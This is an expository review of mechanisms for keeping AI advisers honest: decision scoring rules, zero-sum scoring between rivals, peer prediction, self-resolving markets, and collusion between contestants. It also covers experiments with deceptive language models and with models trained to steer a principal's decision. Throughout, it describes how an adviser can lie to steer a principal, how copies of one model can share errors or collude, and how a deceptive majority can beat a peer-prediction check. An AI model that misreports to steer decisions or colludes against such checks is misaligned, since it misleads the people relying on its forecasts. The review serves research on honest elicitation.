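The adviser gains 0.131 by understating the northern route's chance of on-time arrival, and this halves the cargo's actual chance of arriving on time. It prefers the southern route because a late arrival there is fairly predictable. The company never discovers that the report was false, because it never sees what would have happened on the northern route.

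Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper under the max rule. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "on time" and "late" wouldn't change any scores. Under a quasi-strictly proper rule, an adviser could get its best expected score only by leading the principal to its preferred action and forecasting that action honestly, and it would have no reason to lie about the other actions.

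The reason is easiest to see when outcomes are yes-or-no and the adviser is scored only on its forecast for the action taken. By symmetry, an honest adviser expects the same score on an action with a 0.25 chance of success as on one with a 0.75 chance. Strict propriety makes the curve of expected honest scores bend upwards, so the expected score midway, at 0.5, must be lower. The adviser therefore prefers an action with a 0.25 chance of success to one with a 0.5 chance.

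### Ways to keep a single adviser honest

The principal could choose its action partly at random. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) give every action a nonzero probability and divide the adviser's score by the probability of the action taken. An action with a 10% probability is therefore scored a tenth of the time, but its score is multiplied by ten. The adviser's expected total is the sum of its expected scores for all the actions, regardless of their probabilities, so it does best to forecast the outcome of every action honestly.

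Suppose the company takes the route with the better forecast 90% of the time. An adviser that reports honestly expects a total score of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. If it instead reports 0.2 for the northern route, it expects −1.479, even though the company will then usually go south.

In exchange, the company sends one cargo in ten the worse way. If it lowers that chance to 1%, it has to multiply some scores by 100. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that honesty can't be strictly best for every action unless every action has some chance of being chosen, and that the principal's possible loss grows without limit as any of those chances approaches zero. A principal with a fixed budget can work out the smallest chance its budget allows. For example, if its largest possible payment on an action is 5 before dividing by the action's chance, and its budget is 100, the action needs a chance of at least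 5%. The researchers concede that a manager who promised to hire the worse candidate now and then wouldn't be believable. The promise is even harder to keep when one of the actions would be a disaster.

Another remedy is to give the adviser a stake in the result. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, every scoring rule that rewards both honest recommendations and honest forecasts amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the principal's project. One such rule is the quadratic score plus a bonus of 1 for success, which also discourages an agent from delaying a ship. Reporting r under this rule is equivalent to receiving a fixed payment of 1 and buying 2r shares for a total of r², where each share pays 1 if the cargo arrives on time. Each additional share costs more than the last, so the adviser buys until the price equals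 the probability it assigns to on-time arrival. It expects a profit of 0.25 on the northern route and 0.0625 on the southern one, so it wants the company to go north. Othman and Sandholm's theorem doesn't apply to this rule because the rule isn't symmetric.

Shares give the adviser a strict incentive to report the expected value of the recommended action honestly, but not the probabilities behind it. If the company cares how late its cargo is, it learns the average cost of the delay but can't be sure of getting an honest probability for each possible delay. Paying for those probabilities would again make predictable actions more attractive to the adviser. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and another action is certain to have a bad outcome. The version of the quadratic score in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example gives an honest adviser 0.1 for recommending the best action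 and 1 for recommending the bad one. When there are several advisers, the principal must also prevent them from betting against the project, because an adviser who did so would gain from a bad decision.

The principal must also be able to value outcomes, which Hudson considers a serious obstacle for general-purpose AI advisers. The principal can wait to value an outcome until after seeing it, but an adviser rewarded according to that valuation may gain from influencing the person who makes it.

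Boeken and colleagues show how the principal can also get honest probabilities if it knows that any two of its actions differ in expected value by more than Δ. The principal pays the adviser the value of the result, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus Δ times a proper score on the same scale. Multiplying by Δ makes the score too small to outweigh the difference in expected value between two actions. With Δ at 0.2 and the quadratic score, the adviser expects a payment of 0.65 if the company goes north and 0.41 if it goes south.

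They also propose a method for decisions that the principal makes many times, which compares the reported probability with the frequency of success after that action, correcting for chance. An honest adviser expects an error of zero on either route, so it no longer gains by steering the company to the predictable one. But it also loses nothing by doing so. It could report 0.2 for the northern route and 0.25 for the southern one and still expect a perfect score.

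### Scoring advisers against each other

Competition can remove an adviser's incentive to steer the principal toward actions with predictable outcomes. In the mechanism that Hudson first published in 2024, each adviser gives a conditional forecast for every action. The principal takes one action, observes the outcome and scores the forecasts for that action with any symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule. Each adviser receives its score relative to its rivals' scores. If all the advisers know the true probabilities, an action with a more predictable outcome raises their scores equally, and subtracting the rivals' scores cancels the increase.

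Under the optimistic-max rule, the principal judges each action only by its most favourable forecast and chooses the action for which that forecast is best. The table gives an example with two advisers, A and B, who both know the true probabilities.

| A reports (north, south) | B reports (north, south) | Route taken | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | North | 0 | 0 |
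| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | North | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | South | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.25 | South | −0.253 | +0.253 |

In the second row, A tells the lie that worked for a lone adviser. Because B forecasts honestly, the cargo still goes north, and A gets a bad score for its false report. In the third row both advisers lie and neither loses, but this isn't an equilibrium because either could gain 0.223 by telling the truth about the northern route.

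Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the principal takes its preferred action and all the advisers forecast that action honestly. The proof goes as follows:

1. An adviser that reports every true probability expects at least 0, because nobody can expect a better score than the truth earns. The scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium everyone expects exactly 0.
2. Suppose an adviser makes some action look better than the best action really is. The principal takes an action that someone has overstated in this way. Another adviser can forecast that action honestly without changing the choice, since only the most favourable forecast counts, and expect a positive score. This contradicts step 1.
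3. Suppose instead that an adviser understates the best action. If another adviser forecasts it honestly, the principal takes it, because by step 2 nothing else looks better. The honest adviser again expects a positive score, which contradicts step 1.
4. The only possibility left is that everyone is honest about the best action and the principal takes it.

The advisers can still be somewhat dishonest about actions that the principal doesn't take. In the example, A could report anything from about 0.08 to just under 0.5 for the southern route without penalty. If A reported 0.01, B could report 0.51 for that route, which would send the cargo south, and expect to beat A by 0.46. The quadratic score limits such lies less strictly and would let A report even 0 here.

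According to a second theorem, a symmetric mechanism can achieve this result only with zero-sum scores. The 2025 version uses a stricter definition of success, under which honesty about whichever action the principal takes must be strictly best, even outside equilibrium. It also lets the principal add any amount to an adviser's score, provided the amount depends only on the rivals' forecasts.

### Other ways to choose the action

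A principal may not want to rely only on the most favourable forecast, so Hudson also considers averaging the forecasts. If the principal wants the highest expected value, the result still holds with two advisers. With three or more it can fail, because one honest adviser may not be able to move the average far enough to correct the others.

The principal can also pick an adviser at random and follow its forecasts, which works with any number of advisers. If A understates its forecast for the northern route and B is honest, the company follows each adviser half the time, and A gets −0.112 on average.

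Randomising over actions gives advisers a strict incentive to be honest about more of them. Unlike Chen, Kash and colleagues' mechanism, Hudson's lets the principal randomise only among actions it would accept if it knew the true probabilities. The hospital, for example, would never have to withhold care from a patient who badly needed it. The principal could instead make honesty strictly best for every action by always choosing an action on which the advisers disagree, if one exists, but then even a tiny error by one adviser could lead it to take a terrible action.

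All these rules require the principal to describe its actions in enough detail. If the company asks only about routes and decides on the ship's speed later, the forecasts can still influence the speed. But listing every combination of route and speed could make the list very long. Hudson shows that the principal can search such a list by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking for forecasts conditional on each half, so 1,000 actions require only about ten comparisons. If an adviser first predicts which action the principal will take, one comparison between that action and all the others is enough.

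### An experiment with trained models

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The principal had randomly generated preferences, considered the most favourable forecasts, and chose an action at random, with better-looking actions more likely to be chosen. Hudson deliberately trained the models to account for how their forecasts would affect that choice, so they could have learned to steer it.

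The first test compared ordinary training with two zero-sum versions. In one, the model competed against an exact copy of itself. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. The results were as follows:

- With ordinary training, the model became the most accurate about the actions the principal took, because it steered the principal to predictable ones. Its average accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving.
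- With either zero-sum version, accuracy improved on both measures and the principal's results kept getting better.

The second test started with models that had already learned to steer. Competing against an exact copy reduced the steering about as much as training the model to ignore its effect on the decision. This was expected, because two identical forecasts always get the same score and the effect cancels. The version with two slightly different forecasts worked faster and gave the principal better results. Hudson suggests that it led the principal to try a wider range of actions.

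The findings held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, used more than two forecasts, averaged the forecasts, or had the principal choose only among actions that looked better than the median. They show that, in a small artificial setting, the zero-sum objective removes a learned tendency to steer the decision. They are weaker evidence about separate advisers, because the competing forecasts came from one model and so were based on almost the same information.

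### When one adviser knows more

The proof assumes that every adviser knows the true probabilities. Without this assumption, an honest adviser is no longer guaranteed a score of at least 0. Hudson left the case where advisers have different information for future work.

When advisers hold different beliefs, each expects to gain most on the action where it thinks its rival is most wrong, so it may steer the principal towards that action. Chen, Kash and colleagues had described the same motive in a decision market, where a manager will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The market puts developer A's chance at 60% and developer B's at 80%. A trader agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%. If it trades honestly, the manager hires B and the trader earns nothing. If it raises A's price to 70% and pushes B's price below that, the manager hires A and the trader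 expects to profit from correcting A's price.

Joint scoring can have the same problem. Suppose the well-informed adviser knows that the northern and southern routes have chances of 0.5 and 0.25, while its rival honestly believes they are 0.5 and 0.4. If both report honestly and the company averages their reports, it gets 0.5 and 0.325, goes north, and gives both advisers a score of 0. The informed adviser can score higher by reporting 0.1 for the northern route, which lowers that route's average to 0.3. The company then goes south, where the adviser's honest report of 0.25 outscores the rival's 0.4 by 0.050 on average.

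The optimistic rule prevents this lie, because the rival's 0.5 for the northern route still counts. To send the cargo south, the informed adviser would have to report more than 0.5 for the southern route, which would lower its expected score by more than its lead. But if the rival believed that the southern route had only a 0.05 chance, the informed adviser could report 0.51 and still expect to win by 0.084.

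Optimism can also lead to a worse decision when both advisers are honest. If the rival believes that the southern route has a 0.75 chance, the company will go south unless the informed adviser exaggerates the northern route's chance. The informed adviser has no reason to exaggerate, since it expects to gain 0.549 from the rival's mistake. With many advisers and many actions, the rule will tend to select an action that at least one adviser has badly overestimated.

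Private information can also distort forecasts in a subtler way. Suppose both advisers know that the southern route has a 0.6 chance. The rival has seen a weather report and knows whether the northern route's chance is 0.7 or 0.3. The other adviser hasn't seen the report and believes the northern chance is 0.5. If it reports 0.5, the principal, following the optimistic rule, sends the cargo north only when the rival reports 0.7. The adviser's northern forecast is therefore scored only when the true chance is 0.7, so the adviser does better to report just under 0.6.

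Two copies of one model would have more similar beliefs. But if they share an error, neither has a reason to correct it, and the principal takes the action that both wrongly think is best. The proof also assumes that advisers choose their reports separately. If two advisers agreed to understate the northern route's prospects, each would score 0, so an outside reward for going south could make the agreement worthwhile.

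No later work appears to extend Hudson's theorem to advisers with private information. Boeken and colleagues cite it as a notable solution, but their results concern a single forecaster. An earlier paper, *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), shows that private information can sometimes help. Its agents report simultaneously, and none knows what the others will say, so each thinks any decision is possible. This uncertainty replaces the random choice in Chen, Kash and colleagues' mechanism, so honesty can be strictly best even though the principal's rule is deterministic. The result requires that the agents share the same initial beliefs and that some technical conditions hold. It may not apply to copies of one model that can guess each other's reports. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses decision scoring rules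 to train simulated agents that each have different information.

Even when the advisers have equal information, joint scoring removes only the score's own incentive to steer the decision. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) points out that the random-choice remedy isn't available when the agent has a stake in the decision, and the same limit applies to zero-sum scores.

The principal can avoid much of this difficulty if it can observe outcomes that its decision doesn't affect. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes scoring a recommendation against such an outcome whether or not the principal follows the advice. The shipping company could do this if other firms' ships used both routes that week. It could then score every adviser on both forecasts with an ordinary proper scoring rule. An adviser that understated its forecast for the northern route would lower its expected score,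 even if the company sent its own cargo south.

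## Peer prediction when no outcome can be checked

The shipping company can't always check its advisers' forecasts against an outcome. It may ask whether last month's cargo would have arrived on time by the other route, which nobody will ever observe, or whether a sea wall will still protect a port in 2080, when no adviser will wait that long for a reward. Other questions, such as whether a port's safety plan is adequate, call for expert judgment. And if the company goes bankrupt, it will have no money to reward an adviser that predicted the bankruptcy. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* points out that an adviser asked about this risk has a strong incentive to report a probability of zero, whatever the true risk.

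When no outcome can be checked, peer prediction rewards an agent's report for its statistical relation to other agents' reports. Because the reward depends on what the others report, honesty is generally the best strategy only in equilibrium, when the others are honest too.

A principal that can check some of the answers does better to score a random sample of them. Suppose the company can afford to check one question in twenty. If it picks that question at random after the reports are in and multiplies the proper score by twenty, each agent expects the same payment as if the company had checked every question. Honesty is then each agent's best strategy, whatever the others do. This helps when checking is expensive, but not with the question about 2080, because every agent knows that nobody will check the answer in time.

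### The original mechanism

The simplest scheme rewards two agents when their answers match. An online game from 2004 used it to get people to label images. But it gives players no reason to share what only they know. In the review's example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't recognise the species.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, introduced peer prediction to deal with this problem in product ratings and academic reviews. Their method rewards a rater for how well her report predicts another rater's report, and not for matching it:

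1. Each rater privately receives a signal, such as liking or disliking a product, and reports it.
2. The principal calculates from this report how likely another rater is to report each signal.
3. The principal scores that probability against the other rater's actual report, using a strictly proper scoring rule.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and 85% of raters like a good product while 45% like a bad one. A rater who dislikes the product still believes there is a 0.54 probability that another rater will like it, so if the principal rewarded matching reports, she would claim to like it. Peer prediction instead scores the probability her report implies that the other rater will like the product, which is 0.71 if she reports "like" and 0.54 if she reports "dislike". Since she believes the probability is 0.54, the honest report has the better expected logarithmic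 score, −0.69 against −0.76.

The rater doesn't have to calculate anything, but the principal has to know how common good products are and how often each kind pleases people. The raters must also share these beliefs. A website with millions of old ratings can estimate these numbers, but the shipping company has no comparable record for a question about a port in 2080.

### Equilibria that carry no information

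In an uninformative equilibrium, the agents' reports don't depend on what they know, yet no agent can gain by changing its own report. Suppose every rater in the example always reports "like". Each report assigns a probability of 0.71 to another rater reporting "like", which is now certain, so each rater scores ln 0.71, or −0.34. A rater who honestly reported "dislike" would score −0.62. If everyone were honest, the average score would be −0.63, so the raters score much higher by ignoring the product.

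In a 2014 experiment that the review describes, Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple peer prediction game over many rounds. The workers soon coordinated on false reports that earned them more. A control group that received a fixed payment was more truthful. This was a hard test for peer prediction because the game made profitable lies easy to find. Telling the truth also took no effort, so the control group had no reason to lie. With harder questions, agents on a fixed payment might not bother to look for the answer.

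AI agents could reach such an equilibrium without conspiring. A training algorithm that makes high-scoring reports more likely could gradually push a group of models towards reporting "like".

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, works even if the principal doesn't know the raters' prior beliefs. It asks each agent for its own answer and for a prediction of what share of the group will give each answer. An agent that gives answer k scores

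ln(actual share giving k / geometric average of the predicted shares for k)

so an answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. The agent also receives a separate score for its prediction, which is highest when the prediction matches the actual shares.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. In the product example, a rater who dislikes the product expects 46% of the others to dislike it, while a rater who likes it expects only 29%. Those who dislike it therefore think the group as a whole is underestimating how common their opinion is. Here are the scores in a large group where everyone is honest:

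| Product | Share who dislike it | Average prediction | Score for "dislike" | Score for "like" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 55% | 37% | +0.38 | −0.30 |
| Good | 15% | 31% | −0.73 | +0.22 |

A rater who dislikes the product thinks there is a 0.79 probability that it is bad. She expects to score 0.15 if she says she dislikes it and −0.19 if she says she likes it.

The original version needs a large group, though later versions work with two or three agents. It still assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs, and it still allows uninformative equilibria. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, each agent scores zero. When the answer and the prediction carry equal weight, an honest group's scores also add up to zero, so the group earns nothing extra by being honest.

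Most experiments with human subjects followed Prelec's suggestion to tell participants that honesty would maximise their reward, instead of explaining the formula. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, these experiments mainly show that people become more honest when a researcher tells them honesty will be rewarded. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, participants said which names they recognised and then saw only their scores. They claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on, which is better evidence that the scores themselves had an effect.

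### Subtracting agreement on different questions

If agents answer many similar questions, the principal can measure how often they would agree without paying attention to the question. The review credits this idea to a 2013 paper by Dasgupta and Ghosh. Two agents each answer several yes-or-no questions. The principal gives them 1 if they agree on a question they both answered, then subtracts 1 if one agent's answer to another question matches the other agent's answer to a different one. On average, the reward is

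probability of agreeing on the same question − probability of agreeing on different questions

Suppose the right answer to half the questions is "yes", and agents mistake "yes" for "no" as often as "no" for "yes". Two honest agents that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agree with probability 0.68 (0.64 that both are right plus 0.04 that both are wrong). The table compares them with other pairs.

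| Pair of agents | Agree on the same question | Agree on different questions | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right 80% of the time, independent errors | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always answer "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One right 80% of the time, one always answers "yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One always right, one right 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Two copies right 80% of the time that always err together | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

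Two agents that always answer "yes" now get no reward, because they agree as often on different questions as on the same question, and the subtraction cancels their reward. The review reports that honesty becomes the equilibrium with the highest reward if the agents share the same prior beliefs and each answer several yes-or-no questions. Later versions allow more than two possible answers.

But the method rewards shared errors. The two copies earn almost three times as much as the independent agents, although they are no more accurate. If two agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of ρ, each expects a reward of 0.18 + 0.32ρ. At ρ = 0.5 that is 0.34, more than a perfect agent expects when its partner is right 80% of the time.

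Suppose three of the shipping company's candidates are copies of one model and the fourth is always right. The fourth earns 0.30 with each of the others, while each copy averages 0.43, so the best candidate ranks last. WOMAC can make a similar mistake, but the company can then check for it by comparing each candidate's record with the outcomes. It can't do that here because it has no outcomes.

A shared error doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to lie. If each copy knows only its own answer, reporting it is still the best strategy. But an agent that knows both the right answer and what its peers will say gets a higher reward by repeating their answer. The fourth candidate could raise its reward from 0.30 to 0.50 by imitating the copies' mistakes, and using the formula as a training reward would push a model to do the same. The subtraction also removes only agreement that doesn't depend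 on the question, so agents that answered "yes" whenever a question had an even number of words could also earn about 0.50 without knowing anything about ports.

### From answers to probabilities

Peer prediction methods usually elicit an answer from a short list, not a probability. An agent that gives a safety plan a 0.55 probability of being adequate and one that gives it 0.95 will both answer "yes", though the company may need to know the difference before it sends a ship.

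Scoring one agent's probability against another's with a proper scoring rule doesn't elicit honest reports. Suppose two agents start at 0.5, and each then sees an independent signal that is right 80% of the time. An agent that sees a "yes" signal believes 0.8, but it expects the other agent to see the same signal with probability only 0.68. It therefore expects the other's honest report to average 0.61, and does best to report that number itself. If the other agent adjusts its report in the same way, the best report falls to 0.54. As the agents repeat this reasoning, it falls to 0.51 and eventually to 0.5, whatever they saw.

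This problem disappears if the agent thinks the other agent knows everything it knows and more. Karger and colleagues tested a version of this in 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online. Some participants learned that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. These participants forecast more accurately than people with no incentive to be accurate, and not significantly worse than people scored against real outcomes. According to the review, participants may have trusted the superforecasters much more than themselves, so the result may not carry over to agents with information that their peers lack.

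### Self-resolving prediction markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, turn this idea into a market that elicits probabilities without ever observing an outcome:

1. Agents report a probability one after another, and each sees all the earlier reports.
2. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
3. The last k agents receive a flat fee. The market pays every earlier agent by comparing its report with the final one.

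If an agent moves the probability from q₀ to q and the final report is r, it receives

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

This is the logarithmic market scoring rule with the final report in place of the outcome. The final agent has seen every earlier report, so it should be the best informed.

An early agent might try to mislead the final one. To prevent this, the market pays the last k agents a flat fee. Suppose the price is 0.5, and the other agents know that the next agent has either strong evidence for "yes", which would raise its belief to 0.9, or weak evidence against, which would lower it to 0.4. It has the weak evidence but could report 0.9 as if it had the strong evidence. The table shows its expected payment, multiplied by 100, if the final agent believes its report. Each later signal is independent and right 80% of the time.

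| Later signals known to the final agent | Honest report of 0.4 | False report of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 36.8 |
| One | 2.0 | 18.3 |
| Two | 2.0 | −4.9 |

If no later signals arrive, the final agent repeats the lie, so the lie looks like an excellent forecast. As more evidence arrives, the final report depends less on the lie and more on the truth.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that with enough later signals, there is an equilibrium in which each agent reports honestly and believes the earlier reports. By their formula, six later signals are enough if every agent's signal is right 80% of the time. To pay about 20 agents by score on average, the company would then end the market with probability 1/26 after each report.

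The proof assumes that agents start with the same beliefs, that none of their signals is too weak or too strong, and that the signals are independent once the truth is fixed. Signals from copies of one model may not be independent in this way. If the next six agents all read the same document in the same way, the final agent learns only one new signal, and the false report in the example still earns 18.3.

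Uninformative equilibria still exist but are less attractive. If every agent leaves the price unchanged, each earns only the flat fee. The first agent can earn more by moving the opening price to any number that all the others then repeat. Agents could also all swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" without losing anything.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran no experiment and call for empirical tests. The closest example in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* is an unplanned one, from a market on whether psychology studies would replicate. The replications were running late, so the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. The market correctly predicted 75% of the results, but this doesn't test the incentives, because the traders had expected payment based on real outcomes.

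### Using one model's answer to predict another's

Two research teams have applied peer prediction to language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use it to evaluate and train models on questions that are too hard for the supervisor to check. Their method has three roles:

- The source is the model whose answer the method is evaluating.
- The target is another model that answers the same question.
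- The expert is a model, possibly a much weaker one, that tries to predict the target's answer, first without seeing the source's answer and then with it.

The source's score is the improvement in the expert's prediction,

ln(probability of the target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln(probability of the target's answer)

If the source's answer raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the source scores 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source scores −0.69. Every participant takes a turn as the source with every other participant as the target. The answers are long and include the models' reasoning. Before predicting, the expert sees the same source and target's answers to three other questions, so it can learn how their answers are related.

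Qiu and colleagues prove that if the agents share prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected score. The theorem allows the agents' errors to be correlated. In the honest equilibrium, the expected score is the mutual information between two agents' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. For two independent agents that are right 80% of the time on balanced yes-or-no questions, this is 0.07. For two copies of one such agent, which always err together, it is 0.69. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that honest answers are accurate.

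The researchers used 37,079 training questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine, and hid the correct answers. Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B acted as participants, and one was told to deceive. The expert was SmolLM, which has 135 million parameters. The researchers first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a model grade the answers directly, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters.

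The method also became better at detecting deception as the participants became stronger relative to the expert. The researchers compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model, using experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Models that graded answers directly did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participant was more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can often predict the target's answer by itself, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer hurts its prediction more and scores much lower.

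The detailed results don't always follow this pattern. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest version higher on 54% of questions when the participants were the same size as itself, and on 80% when they had 3 billion parameters. But a Qwen2.5 expert with 7 billion parameters scored it higher on 81% of questions when the participants had only 1.5 billion. For one with 3 billion parameters and participants with 7 billion, the figure was 44%, which is worse than chance.

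Deception is also easier to detect than mistakes. With experts of up to 1 billion parameters, correct answers tended to score higher, but the correlations between score and correctness were weak (0.05 to 0.19). With an expert of 7 billion parameters, wrong answers tended to score higher (−0.16), while direct grading by a model of that size had a correlation of 0.24. Averaged over whole subjects, scores rose with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) but not in the humanities (0.02), and they fell with accuracy in general knowledge (−0.56). The researchers recommend choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers, so a principal using this method still needs some answers that it can check.

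The researchers acknowledge that the assumption of shared prior beliefs is unrealistic. They prove a second theorem for models whose priors differ, but it requires large, representative groups of participants and experts. With four possible answers, fairly mild disagreement (both of the theorem's bounds on variation set to 1), a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1,500 of each. This is far more than in the experiments, which often used four participants and one expert. The researchers hypothesize that models disagree less in science and mathematics, which would explain the better results there, but they didn't measure the disagreement.

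One experiment tested whether the method merely rewards answers for resembling the majority's. It used equal numbers of honest and deceptive versions of three different models, and weaker experts were again better at detecting deception. The result was the same with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. These results make it less likely that the method merely favors the majority, but they don't show how often the honest models shared errors or whether the method rewarded those errors.

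A deceptive majority can defeat the method. In a group of four copies of Llama 3.1 8B with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but when two or three of the four deceived, the deceivers scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, switching from honesty to deception generally lowered a participant's score, even when the other three were deceptive. But with three deceivers, directly comparing scores no longer clearly identified the honest participant, which is a problem for a principal that uses the scores to decide which model to trust.

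### A panel of models that judge one another

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies peer prediction to a panel of judges. One model, the generator, answers questions, and several others, the discriminators, classify each answer as correct or incorrect. The method has no answer key. It rewards the discriminators according to how their verdicts relate to one another, and it rewards the generator when its output agrees with their majority vote.

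To reward a pair of discriminators, the method splits a batch of questions into two halves. For each half it counts how often both said "correct" (a), only the first did (b), only the second did (c), and neither did (d). The payment is

(ad − bc in one half) × (ad − bc in the other half)

If either discriminator always says "correct", both ad and bc are zero, so blind agreement again earns nothing. But this formula too rewards shared errors. In a batch of eight questions where half of the generator's answers are correct, the expected payment is about 1.2 for two independent discriminators that are each right 80% of the time. It is 3.2 for a perfect discriminator paired with one that is right 80% of the time, and 9 for two copies that always err together.

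Chen and colleagues prove that honesty maximises a discriminator's expected payment whatever strategies the others use, provided each discriminator treats all the questions in a batch alike and bases its verdict only on its own judgment of the answer. The theorem does not cover a discriminator that can guess its peers' mistakes.

The models improve their verdicts by repeatedly adjusting their probabilities towards whatever earns more reward, without changing their weights. This process is provably no-regret if the models start near honest behaviour and the reward is well behaved there. Over T rounds, a model's total shortfall from the best fixed strategy in hindsight grows at most in proportion to √T. The experiments used only 10 rounds, so we can infer little about them from the bound.

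According to a second theorem, the strategies converge to a unique, honest equilibrium. It can be unique only among strategies close to honesty, because there is also an equilibrium in which all the discriminators always say "correct". They would earn nothing, but none could gain by changing its own verdicts.

The experiments tested three discriminators, each with about 7 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

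| Questions | Best alternative method | Best single discriminator at the start | Panel's majority vote at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 60.0 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1 | 17.4 | 22.5 |

The panel beat the best alternative method by 3 to 11 points. It beat its own best member by 1 to 8 points, which is the more useful comparison for a principal that could use the best model alone. On GPQA, the final result was still below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

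The theory also assumes that the discriminators' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. Chen and colleagues justify this by saying that the models run separately, but they can still make the same mistakes. One of the discriminators was the same model as the generator, and another was also based on a Qwen model.

The published accuracies on ARC-Challenge allow a rough check of whether the discriminators' errors were independent. At the start, the three discriminators were right 83%, 57% and 60% of the time. Their majority vote was right 71% of the time, close to the 74% or so expected if their errors were independent. At the end, each was right 85% or 86% of the time, but their majority vote was right only 87% of the time, well below the expected 94% or so. The process made the discriminators more accurate but also seems to have made their remaining errors much more alike.

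This method doesn't need the discriminators to share a prior, but the questions in each batch must be similar. The researchers tested the similarity requirement indirectly by varying the batch size from 4 to 15. As batches grew, accuracy was stable on the easiest questions and fell slightly on the others, perhaps because the larger batches were more varied.

Suppose two of the three discriminators call every correct answer incorrect and every incorrect answer correct. The majority vote then rewards the generator for wrong answers, yet the two discriminators earn exactly what they would have earned by being honest. Reversing one discriminator's verdicts changes the sign of ad − bc in both halves, so the product in the payment formula stays the same. A few questions with known answers would expose a panel that reversed all its verdicts, but they might not reveal an error that the discriminators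 share only on questions the company can't check.

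## Collusion between contestants and copies of one model

Groups can exploit mechanisms other than peer prediction. Even if the shipping company can check every outcome, two contestants acting together may earn more by misreporting than by being honest. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, proved this for every strictly proper scoring rule on yes-or-no events, as long as the two disagree.

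### The gain from averaging

Suppose one of the company's candidates believes that the probability of a port closure is 0.6, and another believes it is 0.8. If they share their rewards, they do better under the quadratic score by both reporting 0.7 than by each reporting their own belief.

| Reports | Combined score if the port closes | Combined score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.84 + 0.96 = 1.80 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
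| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.91 + 0.91 = 1.82 | 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 |

The pair gains 0.02 whatever the outcome. A group's total squared error comes from the spread of its reports around their average and the distance of that average from the outcome. If every member reports the average instead, the spread disappears and the distance stays the same.

Neither candidate would do this alone. The one that believes 0.6 expects that reporting 0.7 would lower its own score by 0.01 and raise its ally's by 0.03. To collude, the two need an agreement to share the rewards or an owner who collects both.

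The gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so allies who believe 0.2 and 0.8 gain nine times as much as allies who believe 0.4 and 0.6. Under the logarithmic score, the original pair would both report about 0.71 and gain 0.049.

Relative scores shrink the gain but don't remove it. If c of n contestants are allies, they keep (n − c)/(n − 1) of it, so two allies among the four candidates keep two-thirds, or 0.013. Relative scores always add up to zero, so this gain comes out of the other two candidates' scores, and it disappears if everyone joins. Chun and Shachter calculate that in a large field with equal stakes, a coalition of half the field gains most. Their result for market scoring rules holds only if an outsider trades before each ally and the outsiders' trades don't depend on what the allies do.

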